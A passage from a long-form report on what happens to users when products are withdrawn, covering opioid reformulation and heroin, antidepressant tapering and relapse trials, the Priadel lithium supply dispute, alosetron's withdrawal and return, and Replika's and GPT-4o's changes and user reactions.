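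To test whether the new tablet caused the rise in heroin use, the economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states according to how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Suppose heroin is equally cheap in two states, but one had twice as many people crushing OxyContin. The new tablet should affect that state more. If heroin deaths rise faster there than in the other state soon after August 2010, the new tablet is a better explanation than a nationwide fall in the price of heroin, which would have affected both states.

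The comparison can mislead if the states differed in other ways. States with a lot of painkiller misuse had more reason to close pain clinics and monitor prescriptions, and those measures could also have pushed people towards heroin. Dealers may have expanded first in places where many people already used opioids. Either could produce the same pattern even if the new tablet had no effect.

There is also good evidence that people had begun moving to heroin earlier. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* notes that heroin deaths were already increasing by 2010 and that the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. In *Intertwined Epidemics*, Unick, Rosenblum and colleagues (2013) investigated the connection between painkiller and heroin overdoses using hospital records that end in 2009. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics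 of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* reports that a group of young opioid users in New York first used heroin, on average, less than four years after first using opioids. Some who switched in 2011 would probably have switched anyway.

*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the research on whether laws and reformulations caused the increase as limited, with mixed findings. It also reports that few people who receive an opioid prescription ever move to heroin, but that the likelihood is much higher among those who misuse painkillers, especially by inhaling or injecting them. The new tablet was designed to stop those people from misusing it. We think it very likely that the reformulation drove some of them to heroin, and that some died as a result. We are much less certain what share of the later heroin deaths it caused, and would not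 rely on any single figure.

### Why substitution was safer in one case

The speed of the withdrawal does not explain the difference. Ireland removed co-proxamol abruptly and the United States did the same with propoxyphene, but neither study found a large shift to something deadlier. OxyContin users, by contrast, had a replacement from the first day.

The next available drug mattered much more. For a British patient, it was usually paracetamol or codeine from a pharmacy, in a known dose. These drugs can kill too, but doctors often have time to treat a paracetamol overdose because it acts slowly. A person in a suicidal crisis who found paracetamol in the cupboard instead of co-proxamol was more likely to survive. For someone who had been crushing OxyContin, the nearest equivalent was heroin, which was cheap, illegal and of unknown strength.

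People also wanted different things from the drugs. Pain patients wanted relief and were willing, though often unhappy, to try whatever their doctor suggested. People addicted to an opioid have a strong reason to look for another source, and they usually find one. *The switch from one substance-of-abuse to another* reports that more than three-quarters of drug-dependent people in treatment had at some point replaced their preferred drug with another. Making OxyContin harder to crush did not reduce people's need for an opioid. Wider access to addiction treatment in the summer of 2010, including methadone or buprenorphine, would have given at least some of them a safer opioid than heroin.

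The two groups overlap. Some pain patients misuse their tablets, and a patient whose doctor refuses named-patient supply may also buy pills from a stranger. The British withdrawal went better partly because doctors knew who was taking co-proxamol, had a list of alternatives, and saw most of these patients regularly. It went worst for people like Russell, who were not helped by the alternatives and could keep getting co-proxamol only if a doctor was willing to accept the liability.

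We can use these withdrawals to compare phasing out a product, while still supplying named patients who have no alternative, with removing or replacing it at once.

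## Antidepressants: stopping slowly, and losing the drug altogether

Most antidepressants stay on sale for decades, so patients who want to stop can do so over months and return to an earlier dose if they feel worse. Researchers have therefore been able to compare ways of stopping in randomized trials, which they can hardly do once a regulator has removed a drug. Far less is known about the people who were taking the few antidepressants that left the market. In 2020, about 50,000 British patients also nearly lost Priadel, a brand of lithium that many people with bipolar disorder take to stabilize their moods.

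People who stop an antidepressant may feel dizzy, sick, anxious or sleepless, or have brief sensations like electric shocks in the head. These symptoms are a sign of physical dependence, not of addiction, though *Outcome of antidepressant drug discontinuation with taperingstrips after 1–5 years* notes a debate about how far they reflect dependence.

### Why the last steps must be the smallest

The most widely used antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. Occupancy is the share of these transporters that the drug blocks. It depends on the dose in this way:

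occupancy = maximum × dose ÷ (dose + half-maximum dose)

The maximum is the occupancy that no dose can exceed, and the half-maximum dose is the dose that produces half of it. Occupancy therefore climbs steeply at low doses and then levels off. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, a review of 17 studies with 294 participants, found that occupancy leveled off at about 80%, around the lowest dose doctors usually recommend. In one experiment, raising the dose of paroxetine from 20 to 50 mg increased neither occupancy nor the benefit to patients.

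In 2019 Mark Horowitz and David Taylor used this relationship to argue for a different kind of taper. Suppose a drug has a maximum occupancy of 90% and a half-maximum dose of 2.5 mg. These are round numbers, chosen so that 20 mg gives an occupancy of 80%. The table shows how occupancy changes if a patient cuts the dose by 5 mg at a time.

| Daily dose | Occupancy | Fall since the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
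| 20 mg | 80% | |
| 15 mg | 77% | 3 points |
| 10 mg | 72% | 5 points |
| 5 mg | 60% | 12 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 60 points |

The first dose cut frees hardly any transporters, while the last, from 5 mg to nothing, frees 20 times as many. A patient who managed the first three cuts easily may feel ill after the last and conclude that she can't do without the drug.

To lower occupancy by the same amount each time, the patient has to calculate each dose from the formula. Steps of 20 percentage points take her from 20 mg to 5 mg, then to 2 mg, 0.7 mg and zero, so the first cut is 15 mg and the last is 0.7 mg. A real taper would have more steps, but they would shrink in the same way. Doctors call this hyperbolic tapering, after the shape of the curve. By contrast, an opioid taper that removes a tenth of the starting dose each month has equal steps throughout.

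No company sells a 0.7 mg tablet of a drug that people normally take at 20 mg, so patients have had to split tablets or measure out liquids. Some Dutch patients use tapering strips, which are rolls of daily packets whose doses gradually get smaller. *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants* (van Os and Groot, 2023) studied 608 people who rated their withdrawal symptoms every day while using the strips. Most had tried to stop before and failed, so they were a hard group to help. But fewer than one in six of the 3,956 people who had received strips took part, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to a faster or slower taper.

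The formula predicts how many transporters a dose will block, not how ill a patient will feel. The occupancy studies were small, and few of them tested the same drug at the same dose. *Acceptability and optimisation of resources to support antidepressant cessation*, an Australian study, states that hyperbolic tapering can minimize withdrawal symptoms and that guidelines now recommend slow tapering. But the researchers had designed tapering schedules themselves, and they were testing what patients thought of the instructions. We find the case for shrinking the steps persuasive, because it follows from a well-measured curve and the main drawback for the patient is the extra time. We are much less certain how small the steps need to be and how long each should last.

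### Withdrawal symptoms or relapse

A patient who feels terrible after stopping needs to know whether this is withdrawal, which will pass, or the return of her depression, which may need treatment. Timing is the best clue. Withdrawal symptoms usually start within days of a dose reduction, although with fluoxetine, which leaves the body slowly, they can take weeks. Depression tends to come back more gradually. If the patient returns to her previous dose, withdrawal symptoms often fade within days, whereas an antidepressant normally takes weeks to relieve depression.

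A woman who is dizzy and tearful three days after her last tablet is probably in withdrawal. If she instead feels well for four months, then stops sleeping and no longer wants to see her friends, she is probably relapsing. Many cases are harder to tell apart because anxiety, low mood and poor sleep can occur in both. The Australian study reports that patients and doctors frequently mistake withdrawal for relapse, and that people then stay on the drug long term. They may take it for years to treat a problem caused by stopping it too fast.

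Researchers disagree about how common withdrawal symptoms are. The Australian study estimates that around half of the people who try to stop have symptoms, and that these can last for weeks, months or sometimes longer. Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest a smaller problem. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler and colleagues, 2024) found that about 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, but so did about 17% of people who stopped a placebo. The difference suggests that the drug caused symptoms in roughly one person in seven. *Incidence and Nature of Antidepressant Discontinuation Symptoms* (Kalfas and colleagues, 2025) found that people who stopped had, on average, about one more symptom in the first week than people in the comparison groups.

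The placebo comparison matters because people asked about headaches and poor sleep will report some anyway. But many people in these trials had taken the drug for only a few months, so their results may not apply to someone who has taken it for ten years. Surveys reach more long-term users, but they also attract people who had trouble stopping. An average of one extra symptom could mean that most people have none while a few have many. It seems safe to say that most people can stop without much trouble, and that a minority, probably larger among long-term users, cannot.

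### Stopping and relapse

The ANTLER trial tested what happens when people who feel well stop an antidepressant they have taken for a long time. Researchers recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices in England. The protocol, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, required participants to have had at least two episodes of depression, to have taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, and to be well enough to consider stopping. One group stayed on their usual drug. The other received tablets with less and less of it until, after eight weeks, they were taking only a placebo (*Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?*). Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

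Over the following year, 56% of those who stopped relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued, or about one extra relapse for every six people who stopped. The drugs clearly protected some patients, but many relapsed while still taking them. *Neuropsychological markers of antidepressant action*, a later analysis of the same trial, notes that more than 40% of those who stopped did not relapse during the year. Nobody can yet predict which patients will relapse if they stop.

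Some of the extra relapses may have been withdrawal. The paper on tapering strips calls this "withdrawal confounding" and says it threatens the validity of trials like ANTLER. A person in withdrawal can score as depressed on a questionnaire about sleep, worry and low mood. Patients who felt dizzy may also have guessed that they were on the placebo and begun to expect a relapse. The taper ended in week eight, and the researchers assessed patients at 6, 12, 26, 39 and 52 weeks, so withdrawal would mostly have distorted the early results unless the symptoms lasted for many months. We doubt that it explains the whole difference.

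The largest comparison of stopping strategies so far is *Comparison of antidepressant deprescribing strategies in individuals with clinically remitted depression* (Zaccoletti, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026), which The Lancet Psychiatry published in December 2025. It covered 76 randomized trials with 17,379 adults, according to Epocrates' *What's the best way to deprescribe antidepressants?* (2025). Sixty trials concerned depression and 16 anxiety, and the trials followed people for 10 to 11 months on average (Scimex's *Slowly coming off antidepressants with support could reduce depression relapse*). It used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two strategies that no trial has tested against each other. For example, trials comparing slow tapering with staying on the drug can be combined with trials comparing abrupt stopping with staying on it, to estimate how slow tapering compares with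 abrupt stopping.

People who tapered slowly with psychological support relapsed into depression about as often as people who stayed on the drug. Slow, supported tapering roughly halved the risk of relapse compared with stopping abruptly or tapering fast, and the researchers estimated that it would prevent about one relapse for every five people. These two figures imply that around 35% to 40% of people relapse after stopping quickly, and 15% to 20% after a slow, supported taper. There was too little evidence to be confident about anxiety.

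The researchers counted any taper longer than four weeks as slow and anything shorter as fast, according to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research. ANTLER's eight-week taper was slow by this standard, but the trial did not add therapy, and people who tapered still relapsed more often than those who stayed on their antidepressants. Therapy may therefore matter as much as speed. The comparison also can't show whether a year-long taper is better than a two-month one.

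Christiaan Vinkers, a psychiatrist in Amsterdam, called the review the most comprehensive to date but described the certainty of the evidence as mixed (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*). The trials had little data on withdrawal symptoms (Psychiatric News' *slow tapering of medication and psychological support limits depression relapse*), so some of the relapses after abrupt stopping may have been withdrawal that nobody recognized. The distinction may not matter much to a patient deciding how to stop, because a slow taper is likely to help with either. It matters more for deciding who needs to go back on the drug.

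### Antidepressants that left the market

All these trials recruited people who were well and willing to try stopping. ANTLER excluded anyone currently depressed. When an antidepressant is withdrawn from sale, everyone taking it has to stop or switch, including people in the middle of an episode and people for whom nothing else has worked. They would probably do worse than the trial participants, but we have very little information about them.

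Amineptine, sold as Survector, was a French antidepressant that acted mainly on dopamine, another chemical messenger. By 1990 French drug-safety centers had analyzed 155 cases of abuse. It was withdrawn from the French market in 1999 because people abused it and became dependent on it, and because it could damage the liver and cause acne (NCATS).

People who were dependent on amineptine had the most to gain from its withdrawal and were also the most likely to suffer when supplies stopped. They needed treatment for dependence as well as continued treatment for depression. A chemically similar antidepressant, tianeptine, remained available. France recorded 45 new cases of tianeptine abuse between 2006 and 2010, according to Prescrire's *Tianeptine (Stablon°) as an antidepressant*, which criticized the authorities for ignoring the risk. Removing amineptine had not dealt with the risk from this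 similar drug. Because the cases came at least seven years after amineptine was removed, they aren't evidence that its former users had switched to tianeptine.

The maker of nomifensine withdrew it in 1986 after some patients developed a dangerous anemia in which the body destroys its own red blood cells. Nefazodone caused rare but sometimes fatal liver failure, and its original manufacturer stopped selling it in the early 2000s. Other companies could still sell generic versions in the United States, so patients there who depended on nefazodone could stay on it if a doctor agreed that the benefit was worth the risk. Like propoxyphene, both drugs could injure people who took them as prescribed, so exceptions were hard to defend.

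Nobody seems to have followed the patients who lost any of these three drugs to see how many tapered, switched, relapsed or killed themselves. It is also hard to find out what their doctors offered them or whether any patients objected. Some surely did, because people who have tried several antidepressants before finding one that works don't give it up lightly. The lack of recorded complaints is weak evidence that the withdrawals went smoothly, because depressed patients in the 1980s and 1990s had few ways to make a complaint public.

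### Priadel and the five-year promise

Lithium prevents episodes of mania and depression in bipolar disorder and reduces the risk of suicide. Its level in the blood must stay within a narrow range, because too little does not work and too much can damage the kidneys or kill. Brands release lithium at different speeds, so UK guidance is to prescribe it by brand and keep patients on the one that suits them.

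In 2020 about 50,000 people in the UK took Priadel, some 86% of everyone on lithium carbonate tablets, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Essential Pharma* (2020). Essential Pharma had bought Priadel from Sanofi in 2018, when its group already owned Camcolit, the closest alternative. A hundred 400 mg tablets cost £4.02 for Priadel and £48.18 for Camcolit. Camcolit had cost £4.30 until 2015, when the government agreed to an increase of more than 1,000%.

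On 6 April 2020, Essential Pharma told the Department of Health and Social Care that it would stop supplying Priadel in October because the price did not cover its costs. The law required this six months' notice. The company and the department could not agree on a new price, but the company offered to continue supplying the drug until April 2021.

The department sent its public alert on 21 August, more than four months after the company's notice. Every patient would need an individual plan, a blood test before switching and another every five to seven days until their lithium level was stable. Even with only three tests each after the switch, patients would have needed 200,000 blood tests in all, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The alert suggested Camcolit, Liskonum and a generic tablet as alternatives, and advised patients who switched to return leftover Priadel to a pharmacy to avoid confusion,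 according to Chemist+Druggist's *Priadel 200mg and 400mg tablets discontinued from April 2021*.

Pharmacists, family doctors, psychiatrists and patients objected immediately. They wrote to the health secretary, Matt Hancock, urging him to agree a fair price and keep Priadel available, and warned that stopping lithium suddenly carried a significant risk of relapse (Aston University (2020)). The Royal Pharmaceutical Society also warned of a "huge extra cost" to the NHS (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *RPS warns of 'huge extra cost' to NHS after bipolar drug withdrawn* (2020)).

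The CMA acknowledged that doctors could move patients to another brand if they managed the change carefully, and that nobody knew exactly how equivalent Priadel and Camcolit were. But if 50,000 people had to switch within months, many would have done so without close attention from a doctor.

The health department asked the CMA for an emergency order to stop the withdrawal while it investigated. The CMA opened its investigation on 5 October. It suspected that Essential Pharma was using the threat of withdrawal to force up the price of Priadel or to push patients onto Camcolit, which would have earned the group far more. The company told the CMA almost at once that it would keep supplying Priadel while they discussed the price, so the order was never needed. NHS Scotland (2020) told doctors that they no longer needed to move patients to other brands. It is unclear how many patients had already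 switched.

Essential Pharma and the department agreed on a higher price on 5 November. On 18 December the CMA accepted commitments from Essential Pharma and closed the case without deciding whether the company had broken the law. For five years, the company had to supply enough Priadel to meet the needs of UK patients, on terms agreed with the department, and could not give notice of discontinuing it. If it sold or licensed the drug, the buyer or licensee would have to keep the same commitments. The company also had to send the CMA a signed statement of compliance each year.

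The promise did not apply if contract manufacturers could not make the tablets. Essential Pharma could also ask the CMA to release it from the promise if its costs rose and the department refused a price increase. The CMA did not have to agree, but the possibility gave the company some bargaining power.

Several health bodies told the CMA that five years of security would only postpone the problem. NHS England wanted the company to give at least two years' notice of any later withdrawal, to avoid a "cliff edge". A mental health trust in Sussex said that six months was too short to switch patients safely. It suggested three years for drugs with a narrow safe range, along with an analysis of how each withdrawal would affect patients. Another trust objected to closing the investigation. The CMA replied that notice periods were a matter for the government and that it could investigate again if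 the company repeated its conduct. Sandra Gidley, president of the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, still wanted clarity about what would happen after five years (Chemist+Druggist's *RPS*).

We think the trusts were right about notice. The CMA could act only if it suspected a breach of competition law. A company with no expensive alternative to sell might withdraw a drug simply because it was losing money, and its patients would face the same blood tests and risk of relapse.

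The price rose several times while the commitments were in force, as the list prices per 100 tablets show.

| Date | Priadel 200 mg | Priadel 400 mg |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | £2.76 | £4.02 |
| Before July 2023 | £7.50 | £8.50 |
| July 2023 | £12.46 | £14.12 |
| October 2024 | £16.42 | £18.60 |
| September 2026 | £16.42 | £18.60 |

The 2023 increase appears in *July 2023 Reimbursement Price Changes* (2023) from NHSBSA, the agency that publishes drug prices for the health service in England. The 2024 increase appears in a later NHSBSA notice. Neither breached the commitments, which left prices to the company and the department. A patient who takes two 400 mg tablets a day uses 730 a year, which would have cost about £29 at Priadel's 2020 price and £136 at its 2024 price, compared with £352 for Camcolit at its 2020 price. For 50,000 such patients, keeping Priadel would cost the health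 service about £5 million a year more than before, whereas moving everyone to Camcolit would have cost about £16 million more, plus the blood tests. By this rough calculation the higher price was worth paying, although the public can't check whether Essential Pharma's costs justified it.

The commitments ran out in December 2025, but nine months later the sudden withdrawal of Priadel that the trusts feared had not happened. NHSBSA's *Part VIIIA Basic Prices of Drugs* (2026) still listed both strengths at the 2024 prices in July 2026, as did Northern Ireland's list, the HSC Business Services Organisation's *Part I Drugs And Preparations With Tariff Prices* (2026), in September. These listings don't prove that every pharmacy has the tablets in stock. The higher price may be why the drug is still sold, since the company had said in 2020 that it was losing money on it. It is unclear whether any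 new commitment protects patients if the company decides to stop again.

The antidepressant trials test stopping in small, supported steps, and the Priadel case tests binding a supplier to keep a product available for a fixed period.

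## Alosetron: a drug withdrawn and brought back after patients campaigned

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain along with diarrhea or constipation. Patients rely on it for relief but do not become physically dependent on it, so when they stop taking it, their old symptoms return but they have no withdrawal symptoms. Patients campaigned against its removal from the market and got it back, as users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025. In June 2002, alosetron became the first drug the FDA had allowed to return after a withdrawal for safety reasons, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002).

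### Nine months on sale

On 9 February 2000, the FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhea. The drug blocks some of the serotonin signals that carry pain from the gut to the brain, and it slows the bowel. Carol Clay, a patient in Arizona, had been afraid to leave the house in case she could not find a bathroom in time. "Lotronex made my life normal," she told the Los Angeles Times (Willman, 2001, *FDA Moving to Revive Deadly Drug*). But FDA medical officers estimated that only 10% to 20% of women in the trials had improved because of the drug, and many others improved just as much on a placebo.

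The main danger was ischemic colitis, in which part of the large bowel loses its blood supply and may die. The drug could also cause constipation severe enough to block or rupture the bowel. A few cases of colitis had appeared in the trials before approval, and by June 2000 the FDA had reports of eight more. The agency responded with a leaflet telling patients to stop the drug if their abdominal discomfort got worse. *Lotronex and the FDA* (Horton, 2001) recounts that the agency's own scientists called this advice useless, because abdominal pain is the main symptom of IBS.

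On 28 November the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, met FDA officials and withdrew the drug. By then there had been 49 reported cases of ischemic colitis, 21 of severe constipation and five deaths. The FDA (2000) advised patients to ask their healthcare providers about other treatments.

The FDA had not insisted on a complete withdrawal. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug center, wrote to patients three weeks later that the agency had offered the company a restricted program to keep the drug available to severely affected people under close monitoring (Woodcock (2000), in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*). A company executive had called the proposed controls "no-gos". The sociologists Courtney Davis and John Abraham later obtained internal FDA documents and concluded that the company had not thought a restricted drug would be commercially viable. The blog post *The "Emergent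 Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (2011), which summarizes their study, adds that the FDA's offer was quite close to the plan the company accepted in 2002. Patients with severe IBS therefore went without the drug for two years largely because of a business decision, though many directed their anger at the FDA.

### The campaign

Within weeks, scores of patients were writing to Woodcock. Two groups led the campaign. The Lotronex Action Group grew out of an online self-help forum run by Jeffrey Roberts. The International Foundation for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders (IFFGD) was a patient charity that got most of its funding from Glaxo, according to the same blog post. An FDA insider suspected that Glaxo was behind the Action Group too, but nobody has proved it.

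Woodcock encouraged the campaigners. In February 2001 she advised one of them to "make sure your voices are heard on the severity of the condition". She was also negotiating with the company, which had become GlaxoSmithKline after a merger. In April one of its executives told her he feared that a public meeting of outside advisers would become a "media circus" and that the advisers might reject what the two sides had already agreed. According to an e-mail that Willman quotes, Woodcock replied that "we can manage" the media and agreed that the risk of rejection was "a real liability". Officials planning the meeting did not expect to let the advisers vote on whether the drug should return.

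Meanwhile, new evidence had made alosetron look more dangerous. The label put the risk of ischemic colitis at 1 in 700, but an FDA epidemiologist, Zili Li, calculated that a woman who took alosetron for three months had a 1 in 218 chance of developing it. Terry Romeo, who managed a doctor's office in Pennsylvania, had taken the drug for three weeks and stopped when she became constipated. A few days later, surgeons found that her bowel was gangrenous and removed her colon. She said IBS was "not worth risking your life for". Clay still wanted the drug back, although her symptoms had improved on other medicines.

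In January 2002 the FDA wrote to patients that it had to consider two groups separately (FDA's *Lotronex Information* (2002)). Former users with severe disease had already found that the drug helped them. New patients might have mild IBS and would be taking a serious risk for a modest benefit. The agency had proposed interim access to the company early in 2001, but the two were still negotiating a year later.

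Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, had asked the FDA in August 2000 to ban alosetron, but he accepted that some former users could have it through a tightly controlled research program. Such programs had supplied about 3,000 patients with the diabetes drug phenformin and about 1,000 with the stomach drug cisapride after those drugs left the market (Wolfe and Stolley, in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*). The alosetron program would have worked much like Britain's named-patient supply of co-proxamol. Wolfe's colleague Larry Sasich wanted to limit the drug to women who had already taken it without harm.

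Treating existing users differently made medical sense. Between 65% and 74% of colitis cases occurred in the first month of treatment, according to IFFGD's *Treatment related risk, benefit, and access in functional GI and motility disorders* (2012). A woman who had taken alosetron for six months without trouble had passed the most dangerous period but was still at some risk.

### The hearing

The advisers met in public on 23 April 2002. Nancy Norton, the founder of IFFGD, presented a survey of 350 people with IBS who had tried 281 treatments between them (Norton (2002), in *Testimony to FDA April 23, 2002*). Fewer than a third were satisfied with what they were taking. Roberts had surveyed 485 current and former alosetron users, 59% of whom reported no side effects. In a second survey, 96% of people with IBS said they would sign a consent form to get the drug (Roberts (2002), in *FDA Advisory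 Committee for Lotronex*).

Roberts found his respondents through a self-help group, which people badly hurt by the drug had less reason to join. Even so, 1% of them reported ischemic colitis, several times the rate on the label. According to Davis and Abraham, nobody who had nearly died of colitis spoke at the hearing.

Wolfe and the epidemiologist Paul Stolley argued against the drug's return. In one large trial, 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron had developed ischemic colitis within 24 weeks, compared with none of 899 on traditional treatment. Stolley predicted more deaths and a second withdrawal. California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends Irritable Bowel Treatment Lotronex Be Sold Again* reports that the committee nevertheless voted 16 to 2 to bring the drug back with significant restrictions. The FDA agreed on 7 June. FDA official Victor Raczkowski said there had been "a lot of pressure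 not to do it" but that patients' demand had been strong.

### The restrictions and how they loosened

The drug was now only for women with severe IBS, mainly with diarrhea, who had not been helped by conventional treatment. The FDA (2002) estimated that fewer than 5% of IBS cases were severe, and only some of those involved mainly diarrhea. Sales resumed in November 2002 on these terms:

- Doctors had to enroll in a program run by the manufacturer, declare that they were qualified to diagnose and treat IBS, and agree to report serious side effects.
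- Patients received a leaflet about the risks and signed an agreement with their doctor.
- Treatment started at 1 mg a day, half the original dose. After four weeks, a patient whose symptoms persisted could go up to 2 mg (*The relationship between dosing of alosetron and discontinuation patterns* (2007)).

Some of the FDA's own reviewers had wanted stricter rules. They had suggested allowing only gastroenterologists to prescribe the drug, and the advisory committee had recommended a national registry of patients, prescribers and pharmacists. The final program included neither measure and relied on doctors to judge their own qualifications. Sasich also objected to leaving safety to a company that had "a huge stake in this drug" (Public Citizen).

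In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline asked for looser rules because doctors were prescribing so little of the drug. An advisory committee refused and told the company to focus on educating doctors (Pink Sheet's *Lotronex Risk Management Plan Should Not Be Changed*). A revised program in 2010 required doctors to complete training and put a sticker on each paper prescription, and pharmacies could not fill a paper prescription without one. In 2016 the FDA dropped the sticker and made the training voluntary, and in September 2023 it ended the program. The label still carries the FDA's strongest warning, and patients still get the leaflet, according to FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*.

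### Use and harm after the return

About 275,000 people took alosetron in 2000. *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010) reports that only 29,072 took it from November 2002 to June 2008, roughly as many as had started it in an average month before the withdrawal.

The company and IFFGD blamed barriers to prescribing, and IFFGD found doctors reluctant to enroll. Many patients were also wary. In IFFGD's 2007 survey of 1,966 people with IBS, 48% said that if regulators withdrew a drug over a possible but unproven risk, it should stay off the market until they had settled the question. Only 19% would have wanted it back. The campaigners may well have spoken for a minority. Still, of the 260 respondents who had been taking alosetron or tegaserod, another withdrawn IBS drug, when it left the market, nearly half said the loss had considerably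 or completely disrupted their control of the illness. Some were recalling events from years earlier.

The restrictions do not seem to have made colitis less common. Up to mid-2008 there were 0.95 cases of ischemic colitis and 0.36 serious complications of constipation per 1,000 patient-years, similar to the rates before the withdrawal. Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013), in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, counted 29 cases of colitis and seven of constipation complications by the end of 2011. The colitis rate had stayed at about one per 1,000 patient-years, while the rate of constipation complications had fallen. These figures include only reported cases, so the true rates are probably much higher. Doctors look for side effects more systematically in clinical trials, and in those held after the drug's return, which covered a much shorter period,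 about four of 998 women on alosetron developed colitis, compared with about one of 411 on a placebo.

Cases became less severe after alosetron returned. None of those that reviewers attributed to the drug up to mid-2008 led to surgery or death, and all the patients improved after promptly stopping it. Before the return, the FDA had reports of 45 operations and at least four deaths, from about 514,000 prescriptions. At the same rate, the 203,939 prescriptions filled by mid-2008 would have led to about 18 operations and one or two deaths. Chance could easily explain the absence of deaths, but the absence of operations is harder to explain by chance. Doctors and patients who knew the warning signs probably acted sooner, though FDA scientists had called early warning "clearly not feasible" in 2000.

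The count of operations may be incomplete. Wolfe (2004), in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, described a patient who had exploratory surgery for a blocked intestine in the first year or so after the drug returned to the market. The later reviewers presumably decided the case did not meet their criteria. Wolfe also found that one in five prescribing doctors had not enrolled in the prescribing program, and that patients, not doctors, had reported most of the 16 serious cases in that period.

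### Patients' victory or regulatory failure

Supporters of the return see it as a victory for people whom doctors and regulators had not taken seriously. Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients' voices can change drug approval* recounts the campaigners' argument that some patients would accept more risk than regulators expected. IFFGD's survey supports this argument, since 15% of people with severe IBS said they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of death for complete relief. Alosetron did not offer complete relief, but its risk of death was far lower than 1 in 100. The FDA strongly associated seven deaths with the drug among 275,000 users, or about one in 39,000. Even if doctors had reported only a tenth of the deaths, the risk would have been about one in 4,000.

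Later events mostly favor the supporters. The second withdrawal that Wolfe and Stolley predicted has not happened in more than 20 years. When the FDA ended the program, it said reports of harm had been stable since 2002 and had not become more severe after it loosened the rules in 2016. However, falling use helped keep the number of cases down. Two American gastroenterology associations now conditionally recommend alosetron for women with severe symptoms who have not responded to other treatment, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. Public Citizen still disagrees, and its guide *Worst Pills, Best Pills* lists the drug as "Do Not Use".

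Critics thought the FDA was giving way to GlaxoSmithKline and the patients it funded. In May 2001 Horton, the editor of the Lancet, called the FDA's drug center "the servant of industry" and accused it of settling the matter in private while silencing its own scientists. GlaxoSmithKline denied there was any back channel. *FDA advisers warn of more deaths if drug is relaunched* (Moynihan, BMJ, 2002) reported that some of the agency's own advisers expected more serious injuries and deaths.

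Horton was largely right about the process. Woodcock's e-mails show a regulator discussing with a company how to limit the influence of independent advisers. But the committee eventually voted in public, perhaps because Horton and Willman had exposed the earlier plan. The company also had to accept restrictions that reduced the drug's mass market to a very small one, which would be odd if the FDA were simply serving the company's interests. The advisers in Moynihan's report were right that injuries would continue, but the reviews found no deaths among the cases they attributed to the drug in the first five and a half years.

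Davis and Abraham's criticism of the testimony is harder to answer, because a patient who feels better cannot tell whether the drug or a placebo effect is responsible, however many patients testify. But patients do know how bad their illness is and what risks they would take to relieve it, and the FDA was right to listen to them on those questions. It should also have made sure that the committee heard from someone like Romeo.

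The alosetron case tests the practice of bringing back a withdrawn product under restrictions when its users campaign for it.

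## Replika and GPT-4o: models changed, restored and retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After an outcry, it restored the model for paying subscribers, some of whom had it back in two days, compared with the two years patients waited for alosetron. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later. In 2023, users of Replika, an app for creating an AI friend or partner, had also lost something they valued and then partly regained it. Soulmate, a smaller companion app, closed the same year and did not return.

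### Replika in February 2023

Luka, the company behind Replika, lets each user name a companion, design its appearance and talk to it at any hour. Many paying users treated theirs as a romantic partner and engaged in erotic role-play with it. In February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority raised concerns about risks to minors, and Luka abruptly removed the role-play feature. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

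The companions kept their names and faces. But a man who had ended every day for a year with an affectionate conversation might find one evening that his companion changed the subject whenever he tried to start one. If Luka had not told him about any change, he could well conclude that she had lost interest in him. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

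In late March 2023 Luka restored the earlier version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. This simple form of legacy access let people keep relationships they had already formed without letting anyone start new ones on the same terms. The Italian investigation went on for two more years and ended in a fine of 5 million euros, and Italy still bans the app.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues treated the update as a natural experiment. An early version of their paper covered only Replika. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), that version found that users felt their companion had become someone else, mourned it and reported worse mental health, even though they could still talk to it. The more a user felt that the companion's identity had changed, the more they mourned it and the less they valued the new version.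 The team's experiments supported this explanation. In further studies, people with AI companions felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

The final version, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, adds ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. The team classified 54,861 messages posted to Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each change.

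| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

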